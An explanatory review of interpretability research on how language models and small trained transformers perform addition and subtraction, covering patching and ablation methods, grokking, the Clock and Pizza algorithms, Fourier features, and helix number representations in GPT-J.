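# Arithmetic mechanisms in small and large language models

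## How language models add, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing and do not program it to do arithmetic, but many models complete "226 – 68 =" with "158". Their billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, must somehow implement subtraction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, have been trying to find out how since about 2023.

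Researchers disagree about how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that mid-sized models follow a general method, which places numbers on circles and adds them by rotating from one position to another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, report that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each apply a simple rule, instead of a single method. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two freely available models with six to seven billion parameters, so a difference in models can't be the only reason they disagree. Some models also add much better than others, and it is unclear whether the better ones use an improved version of the same mechanism or a different one.

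### One subtraction from start to finish

All the models discussed here are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "226 – 68 =" becomes four tokens: "226", "–", "68" and "=". Google's Gemma 2 9B instead gives each digit its own token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model needs extra mechanisms to combine the digits into a number.

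For each token the transformer keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it; each one adds something:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and $m_i^l$ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) contributes. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and the MLP transforms each token's vector separately.

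The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the equals sign. That vector starts with no information about 226 or 68, so attention has to bring it there. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues traced this to a few heads. One in layer 16 copies from the first number, one in layer 15 from the second, and one in layer 2 from the operator. When they blocked earlier heads from bringing information from other tokens to those three positions, the model's arithmetic did not get worse, so each head seems to carry little beyond information about the token it copies from. Before these heads copy anything, the MLP in the first layer has already added information about each number to its vector. Some of its units respond to numbers above 100, and others to numbers that end in 8.

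From about layer 16 on, the MLPs at the equals sign write the answer. An MLP's units are its neurons, and Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, give the usual way of splitting an MLP's output $\mathbf{y}$ into their contributions:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i H_i \mathbf{V}_i, \qquad H_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{K}_i)$$

The vector $\mathbf{K}_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ responds to. The closer the incoming vector $\mathbf{x}$ is to that pattern, the larger the activation $H_i$ (with $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function), and the more of $\mathbf{V}_i$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. Llama models use a gated MLP, in which $H_i$ is the product of two values computed separately from $\mathbf{x}$. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers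 correctly, "158" has the highest logit.

The studies examine answers that a model produces in one pass through its layers, without written working. A model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in the text and read them back, so it is a separate subject of study. Most of the studies also keep only the sums that the model gets right, so they explain only how a model reaches correct answers.

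### Tools for finding the parts that matter

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another prompt, to see what it causes. Nikankin and colleagues run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save its activations. They then run it on "226 – 68 =", but overwrite the output of one component, say the MLP in layer 20, with the saved version. If that MLP matters, the probability of 158 should fall and that of 38 should rise. They score the effect as

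$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

with $P$ the probability before the swap and $P^*$ after it. With invented numbers: if 158 drops from 0.9 to 0.3 while 38 climbs from 0.01 to 0.2, the effect is (19 + 2)/2 = 10.5. Most of that comes from the tiny starting probability of 38, so the size of the score means little except in comparison with other components.

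The direction of the swap also affects what it tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Replacing a component's activations in a correct run with activations from another run tests whether the component is necessary. Copying its activations from the correct run into a run on the wrong prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

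Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, then measures how much worse the model performs. For example, a researcher might set the neurons that fire for results between 150 and 180 to zero and check whether the model still gets 226 – 68 right. The choice between zero and the average matters because zero removes all the information in the output, while an average over many sums keeps what the sums have in common (a number comes next) and removes only what differs between them (which number).

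A circuit is the subset of components that does most of the work on a task, and faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives when the researcher ablates everything else:

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{whole model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Suppose the whole model scores 1.0 on 226 – 68, the model with every component averaged out scores 0.2, and the circuit alone scores 0.92. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.92 – 0.2)/(1.0 – 0.2), or 0.9. Nikankin and colleagues measured 0.96 for their circuit in Llama 3 8B. That circuit still contained every MLP, so the figure mostly shows that the model needs very few of its attention heads for arithmetic.

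Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on the method of ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested a well-known circuit that the small model GPT-2 uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. The originally reported score was 87%, but other reasonable-looking choices of ablation gave scores above 100% or below zero. We can therefore learn very little from comparing a score of 0.96 for one model with 0.90 for another, unless the same procedure produced both.

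A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors, without changing the model. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama 3 8B to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on. This fits the account above, but on its own it is only a correlation. A probe might detect from the vector at the equals sign that 226 is even, although the model never uses that fact.

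Patching and ablation provide evidence of cause, as does faithfulness, which is a score based on ablation. Probing provides evidence of correlation. People often overstate what even the causal methods support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note that a successful intervention shows that changing a component changes the output on the prompts tested, but not that the component is *the* mechanism. They checked 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half used stronger causal language than the method supported. Language models did most of the grading, and the share falls from 53.5% to 47% under more lenient coding. The finding is still a good reason to check what was changed in the experiment behind any claim about how a model represents numbers.

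### From where to how

The search for arithmetic circuits in general-purpose language models began with Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They patched activations in GPT-J on questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", then repeated the work on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on arithmetic. They found the layout described above, in which attention carries the operands to the last token and MLPs in the later layers add the result to the residual stream.

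Their best experiment is a control that tests whether late MLPs matter because they hold the operands or because they hold the result. Ordinary patching changes both, so they swapped activations between sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries operands should still have an effect, while one that writes the result should have almost none, since it would write 32 either way. In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, and the other three models showed similar drops. The effect of attention hardly changed. The late MLPs' share was also only 8.7% when the task was to pick a number out of the prompt, so they don't simply handle any numerical output.

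*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports the same division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B but not in GPT-2 XL, which got at most 8% of the sums right. This does not establish that lacking the division makes models poor at addition. The two models differ in much besides skill, and the evidence comes mainly from translating intermediate vectors into words, which observes the computation without intervening in it.

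Baeumel and colleagues point out that the kind of patching used in the 2023 work identifies modules that can produce the right output, but does not show the steps that lead to it. Later researchers investigated what the circuits compute.

### A table, a set of rules, or a method

A model could answer arithmetic problems by memorizing the answers. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, and a model with billions of parameters could conceivably store a large table of answers. If it relied only on that table, knowing 226 – 68 wouldn't help it with 227 – 68, so it should be right on the pairs in its training data and have to guess on the rest.

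Partial rules do better. To compute 226 – 68, a model could combine one neuron that supports every answer from 150 to 180 with another that supports every answer ending in 8, leaving 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron that supports answers with a 5 in the tens place would then single out 158. None of these neurons stores 226 – 68, and the model need not have seen that problem if it learned the rules from other problems. Such a model should therefore often be right on new pairs, but unevenly, with failures where the rules are missing or too weak to outweigh support for wrong answers.

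A general method applies the same steps to every pair. The column subtraction that children learn is one. The Clock algorithm, which adds two numbers by adding their angles on circles, is another. Here a new pair should be no harder than a familiar one of similar size, and errors should come from imprecision rather than from gaps. (There is a limit even so. If a number has its own token and that token never occurred in training, its vector carries nothing for the method to work on.)

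These predictions are difficult to test. Someone who trains a small transformer from scratch can hold sums back and try them later, but it is very hard to know which sums a model trained on a large part of the internet has seen. The categories also overlap. Enough rules of the right kind would answer every sum correctly, and the answers would be the same as those from a method. A method has to be carried out by neurons, and any one of them, examined alone, may look like a rule for answers ending in 8. Two groups could therefore describe the same neurons differently and both be partly right. Evidence about how the neurons' outputs combine would distinguish the two descriptions.

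Neither side claims a complete account of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that combines the circles representing two numbers into those representing their sum, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the same model uses. Nikankin and colleagues describe what they found as something between an algorithm and memorisation.

### Extension, replacement and coexistence

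Suppose a weaker model adds by some mechanism A. If a stronger model keeps A and refines it or adds to it, that is extension. If the stronger model relies on a different mechanism B, and A no longer affects its answers, that is replacement. A third possibility, which neither term covers, is coexistence, where the model uses A and B as separate routes to an answer. Both might contribute to every sum, or one might handle small numbers and the other large ones.

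A probe that finds A in the stronger model does not decide between these, because an abandoned mechanism can leave readable traces. Ablation can, if the researcher removes the mechanisms both singly and together:

| In the stronger model | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension (B builds on A) | Answers fail | The model loses what B added | Answers fail |
| Replacement | Little or no damage | Answers fail | Answers fail |
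| Coexistence, both active | Some damage | Some damage | Answers fail |
| Coexistence, each backs up the other | Little damage | Little damage | Answers fail |

In the case shown in the last row, a researcher who removes only A will see little damage and may report replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem with backup heads, which do nothing for a task until someone disables the head that normally performs it. In known cases the backup makes up for perhaps 70% of the loss, so removing the original head still has an effect, but one that understates its contribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions behind activation patching. Testing for sufficiency helps because either route, given the right activations, should be able to restore the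 answer by itself.

Mechanisms are harder to compare between models than within one model's training, where a researcher can follow the same neurons from one saved version to the next. Two separately trained models have no neurons in common, so "the same mechanism" can only mean the same kind of representation in the same causal role. Models that differ in strength also usually differ in tokenization, MLP design, training text and size. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion, are close in size, but Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% accuracy for GPT-J and 98.0% for the Llama model on sums of two numbers below 100.

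## Small transformers trained to add

The clearest known case of replacement comes from networks far smaller than any language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained single-layer transformers to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. The networks' vocabulary is only the numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, so there are just 12,769 possible sums. The researchers know exactly which of these a network has trained on, so they can test for memorisation directly.

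### The Clock algorithm

Three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock, and the hour hand gets there by rotating. The trained networks add in much the same way, on a dial with 113 positions. Each number $n$ has an angle, and the network's vector for $n$ contains the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle:

$$n \mapsto (\cos wn,\ \sin wn), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

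The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before returning to the start. With $k = 1$, each step is 360°/113, or about 3.19°.

To add $a$ and $b$, the network needs the point at angle $w(a+b)$, but it starts with only the coordinates for $a$ and for $b$. Two identities from trigonometry close the gap:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$
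$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

If $x = wa$ and $y = wb$, the network already has everything on the right-hand side and only needs to multiply and add. For 50 + 80 with $k = 1$, $x$ is 159.29° and $y$ is 254.87°, so

$$\cos(x+y) = (-0.9354)(-0.2611) - (0.3536)(-0.9653) = 0.5855$$

and the other identity gives a sine of 0.8106. Those are the coordinates of the point at 54.16°, which is the position of 17 (17 steps of 3.186° each). The network never has to subtract 113, because 414.16° and 54.16° are the same point on the circle.

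The last step turns this point into a score for every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is 17. A network can do this step easily because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that it can store in its output weights.

With one circle, though, the right answer scores only slightly higher than 18, which scores 0.998. The networks therefore add up scores from several circles with different frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle with $k = 14$, so 25 scores 0.998 on that circle, but it scores –0.990 on the circle with $k = 35$. If all five circles count equally, the total is 5 for 17, about 2.6 for 33, about 1.4 for 25 and about –2.0 for 18.

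Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. They also had causal evidence for this account. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss (a measure of error) rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so whatever else the network was computing was slightly harmful. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

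Nanda and colleagues explained the multiplication less fully. An attention head can multiply because its output is its attention weight on a token times what it copies from that token. In this network, both factors varied with the sines and cosines of the inputs, and two of the four heads produced products of the kind the identities require. The MLP did the rest, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not explain how.

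### Memorising first, generalising later

The main network trained on 30% of the possible sums, about 3,800. Within 1,400 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training sums) it had memorised these but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

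Accuracy alone makes the change look like a sudden switch. To track the two mechanisms separately, Nanda and colleagues measured two further losses on saved versions of the network. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the five Clock frequencies in the logits, which shows how well the Clock works by itself. For the *excluded loss*, they deleted those five frequencies and tested the network on its training sums. Memorised answers have no special connection to those frequencies, so deleting them should barely affect a network that relies on memory but should make one that relies on the Clock fail.

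| Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Clock alone (restricted loss) | Without the Clock (excluded loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, the network showed no visible change and kept answering its training sums correctly, but it was switching from memorised answers to the Clock. The Clock formed well before accuracy on unseen sums improved. That improvement came once the network shed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the Clock on those sums. The two mechanisms therefore coexisted for most of the transition, and the Clock replaced memorisation only at the end. By then the network needed the Clock even for the sums it had once memorised.

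Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all of a network's weights, seems to drive the replacement of memorisation by a general solution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that the general solution is slower to learn but more efficient, since it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Memorising requires more weight with every extra training sum, and the general solution does not, so there should be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. From this account they predicted two behaviours that nobody had seen, and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network goes from perfect accuracy on unseen sums back to low accuracy. In "semi-grokking", the delayed jump in accuracy occurs but ends at partial accuracy.

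Grokking needs fairly particular conditions. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a penalty or constraint that discourages overfitting) never generalised. Networks that trained on 10% or 20% of the sums had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Those that trained on 60% or more generalised straight away, with no period of pure memorisation. So did networks that added modulo 401, where 30% of the sums provides many more examples. The researchers also trained a small transformer on ordinary five-digit addition, with new random sums at every step. It improved on training and test sums together, in several jumps as it learned the separate digits of the answer. When they limited it to 700 examples, grokking occurred again. A language model might therefore not learn addition in the same stages, because it might never have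 memorised a table of answers to discard later.

Later work has mostly confirmed this history. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the same order, with memorisation followed by two stages in which weight decay prunes the leftovers and sharpens the frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats grokking as the setting where this way of tracking a mechanism works most completely. It also notes a limitation: researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could plot the growth of the Clock only because they already knew which five frequencies the trained network would use. Their analysis also did not explain why training finds circles, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) says earlier work has not fully answered that question.

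### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock requires multiplication, which is awkward for the MLPs in these networks. Their ReLU units add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero, so they can't directly multiply one input by another. To see what happens without help from attention, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who named the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention to be equal for every token, so it could only average the vectors of the two numbers. These networks still learned to add perfectly.

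The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint between them, and it lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. On a clock face, 3 and 5 add up to 8, as do 2 and 6. Both midpoints lie in the direction of 4, with the second closer to the centre. The pair 10 and 10 also adds up to 8 on a clock, but its midpoint is at 10, directly opposite 4. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Since no calculation is exact, it works out which pair of opposite slices around that line contains the midpoint, which is where the name Pizza comes from.

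The direction of the midpoint is only half the angle of the sum, and it may point the wrong way along the line. Absolute values fix both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting score for an answer $c$ is the Clock's score times one extra factor:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

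That factor is a weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network reduced to three circles got all of them right.

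The extra factor also helps distinguish the two algorithms, because the logit of the correct answer should depend on the distance between the two inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this with *distance irrelevance*, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network. They also compared the effects of small changes to the first number's vector and to the second's. These effects should be identical if the network only averages the vectors, but they generally differ in a Clock network. The similarity between them, called *gradient symmetricity*, was 99.4% for the Pizza network and 33.4% for the Clock network. When they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

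Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between these two extremes, mixing fixed and learned attention in different proportions. The more learned attention a network had, the more likely it was to use the Clock rather than the Pizza. Wider networks needed more learned attention before the Clock appeared. The researchers suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on held-out test sums. A change in size can therefore change the mechanism without changing accuracy, so if two language models of different sizes appear to add differently, one is not necessarily better at addition.

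Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with some circles following the Clock and others the Pizza, but many more fit neither description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had clearly circular number vectors by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left how these worked for later study. It is a little surprising, then, that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Circles do keep appearing, even in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures. But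 researchers who look for circles may also overlook networks without them.

### One algorithm or two

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. They examined the signals that enter the MLP, where a Clock network should already have the angle of the sum, starting with one network of each kind published by Zhong and colleagues. In the supposed Clock network, the points representing these signals filled a disc, as averaging predicts, rather than lying on the rim of a circle, as a Clock's should. They looked almost the same as the Pizza network's points. The same pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice, and they show that neither of the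 two earlier measures always separates the two designs.

"The same algorithm" may be too strong, however. Their statistical comparison still finds a large difference in gradient symmetricity between networks with fixed and learned attention, and they observe that learned attention does some weak multiplication, which fixed attention cannot do. In both cases, the final scores have roughly the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The new evidence undermines the narrower claim that attention finishes the rotation before the MLP begins, but not the general picture of numbers as angles and a sum as a combined angle.

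McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers both designs, as well as networks with no attention. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. Since 113 is prime, it has no exact sets of this kind, but a circle provides approximate ones. A neuron tuned to the circle with $k = 14$ might support 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, which are neighbours on that circle, while a neuron tuned to another frequency supports a different set that also contains 17. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate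 the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirm this in trained networks with learned number vectors or more than one hidden layer.

Each of these neurons looks like a heuristic that supports a few answers when examined alone, but together they carry out a general method. The method works for every pair of inputs because the neurons' frequencies and phases combine to give the correct answer the highest score.

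### GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how much of what was found for modular addition also applies to ordinary addition, which does not wrap around, in a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. They used GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The released model is very poor at addition, so they first fine-tuned it on 27,400 questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." Both numbers were at most 260, which kept every answer within a single token. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

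The model reached its answers gradually. When Zhou and colleagues translated the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the predictions between layers 20 and 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct answer. They then measured how much each attention and MLP output supported every number from 0 to 520, and split that support into waves. The short waves that stood out had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 520 favours a broad region of numbers around the answer, 108. A wave with a period of 10 favours 98, 108 and 118 equally, and one with a period of 2 favours all even numbers. The five largest waves in the final logits were enough to pick out 108.

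A wave with a long period can't identify the exact answer alone because its peak is too flat to distinguish neighboring numbers. With only the wave of period 520 kept, the model was wrong about 97% of the time, though its answers clustered around the correct one. With only the wave of period 2 kept, the model's answer was correctly odd or even in 99.6% of cases.

To find out which parts of the model supplied which waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long periods or the short ones (roughly 10 and below) from the outputs of attention, of the MLPs, or of both. The accuracies afterwards were:

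| Removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short periods | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

When the long-period components were removed from its MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the short-period components from attention caused errors smaller than 6. So the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines remainders, such as whether the answer is even or what its last digit is.

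The last column complicates this division of labour. Removing the short periods from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when attention still has them, but by 51 points when attention has lost them too. The MLPs evidently carry a good deal of information about remainders that the model can use when attention's information is missing. Attention also plays a larger part in forming the answer here than Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-J, where late MLPs wrote the result. The two studies used different models and interventions, so it is hard to say whether GPT-2 XL really works differently. The filters act on the answers each layer supports, so they do not show how a layer works out that the sum of 15 and 93 ends in 8.

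Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL on the same questions from random weights, without pretraining. It reached 94.44% accuracy, but the short periods never appeared, either in its number embeddings (the vectors that first represent each number) or in its later layers. It had learned only to estimate, and its wrong answers were off by one or two. The much smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95%. The researchers then gave the small model the number embeddings from its pretrained version, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. Training was much faster, and accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs, so pretrained embeddings were enough to fix the small model's errors.

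The one-layer networks, by contrast, found their circles without any text, and the difference may lie in the task. Modulo 113, 56 + 56 gives 112 but 56 + 57 gives 0, so a network can't get close to the answer by estimating the size of the sum. In ordinary addition an estimate is nearly right, so there is much less pressure to learn anything else. Training on sums did not produce short periods in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but they tried only a limited set of training conditions, and modular addition was sensitive to such choices. Other conditions might produce them. Pretraining on text produces short periods regularly, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes them as universal among the language models it examined.

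Models that were not fine-tuned for addition show some signs of the same mechanism. Given four worked examples, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 had the same short periods in their later layers. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, as if it had computed the last digit correctly but misjudged the size. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals are not public, the figure was 100%. These errors are weaker evidence than the filters, because a model that added column by column and missed a carry would also be off by a multiple of 10. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the models, where Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for the Clock itself.

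## GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B: numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that models trained on ordinary text add by a general method. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The largest answer, 198, is a single token in all three models. The models did much worse on a bare "37+45=" than with some text before it, so they added the instruction "Output ONLY a number." for GPT-J and Pythia, and a sentence introducing a correct addition problem for Llama. With these prompts, GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three were less accurate on larger numbers.

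Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J because its simple MLPs are easier to interpret than Llama's gated ones, even though Llama is far better at addition.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark began by running GPT-J on single numbers from 0 to 360 and collecting the vector for each number after the first layer. They split the changes from one number to the next into waves, and the short waves that stood out had periods of 2, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues had already found these periods in the model's later layers. From 0 to 99, the vectors' position along the direction in which they vary most also changes almost linearly with the number. This pattern breaks sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, which is one reason to study sums of two-digit numbers.

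A curve that goes round in a circle while also moving forward is a helix, like a spring. The proposed formula has one straight line and four circles:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ is the model's vector at the token for the number $a$, and $B(a)$ is a list of nine values calculated from $a$. The matrix $C$ maps those values into the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark found $C$ by linear regression, separately for each layer. One of the nine values, the sine with period 2, is zero for every whole number, so the claim is that eight quantities capture nearly everything about $a$ that GPT-J needs for addition.

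Choosing the periods involved some judgement. The wave with period 2 was prominent when the analysis covered 360 numbers but disappeared when it covered 361. There were also many waves with long periods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark picked 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. The evidence for the helix therefore has to come from experiments that test whether the model uses it.

### Adding 37 and 45

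To add two numbers with the Clock algorithm, a model adds their angles on each circle. For 37 + 45, the angles are:

| Circle | Angle between neighbours | 37 | 45 | Sum of angles | Numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | All even numbers |
| Period 5 | 72° | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12 … 77, 82, 87 … |
| Period 10 | 36° | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | All numbers ending in 2 |
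| Period 100 | 3.6° | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | 82 and 182 |

The circle with period 100 would be unreliable by itself. Only 82 and 182 lie at 295.2°, but 81 and 83 are just 3.6° away, so an error of more than 1.8° would produce the wrong answer. If the support for each answer depends on the cosine of its distance from the computed angle, as it does in the small networks, 82 scores 1 on this circle and its two neighbours score 0.998.

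The shorter circles separate neighbouring numbers. If all four circles counted equally, 82 would score 4, while 81 and 83 would score about 1.1. The next-highest scores would be 3.8, for 72 and 92, which share a position with 82 on the three short circles and are only 36° away on the long one. The circles cannot separate 82 from 182, because 100 is a multiple of every period. The model needs the straight line or a longer wave to do that. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons support answers in a pattern with period 200, which would separate the two.

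Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested a simpler method, adding positions on a line. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, added the positions of two numbers and checked whether the result was closest to the position of the correct sum. The line fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but for sums below 100 the method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that models use circles as a kind of error correction, because small errors matter less on a circle with few positions.

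They call this result preliminary, and it applies only to the line GPT-J happens to have. A model that depended on a line might have learned a more precise one. The GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch also did quite well without the short periods.

### Replacing a number with its reconstruction

If a researcher replaces GPT-J's vector for 12 with its vector for 37 while the model computes 12 + 45, the logit for 82 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this, then repeated it with the vector that the helix formula gives for 37. If this approximation raises the logit almost as much as the real vector does, it must contain most of the information the model uses.

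They compared the helix with three other approximations. One had the circles without the line. Another kept the nine leading principal components, the directions in which the actual vectors vary most. The last was a polynomial with terms up to $a^9$, which tests whether any flexible curve would work as well. The table below gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where each method worked best.

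| Task in GPT-J | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
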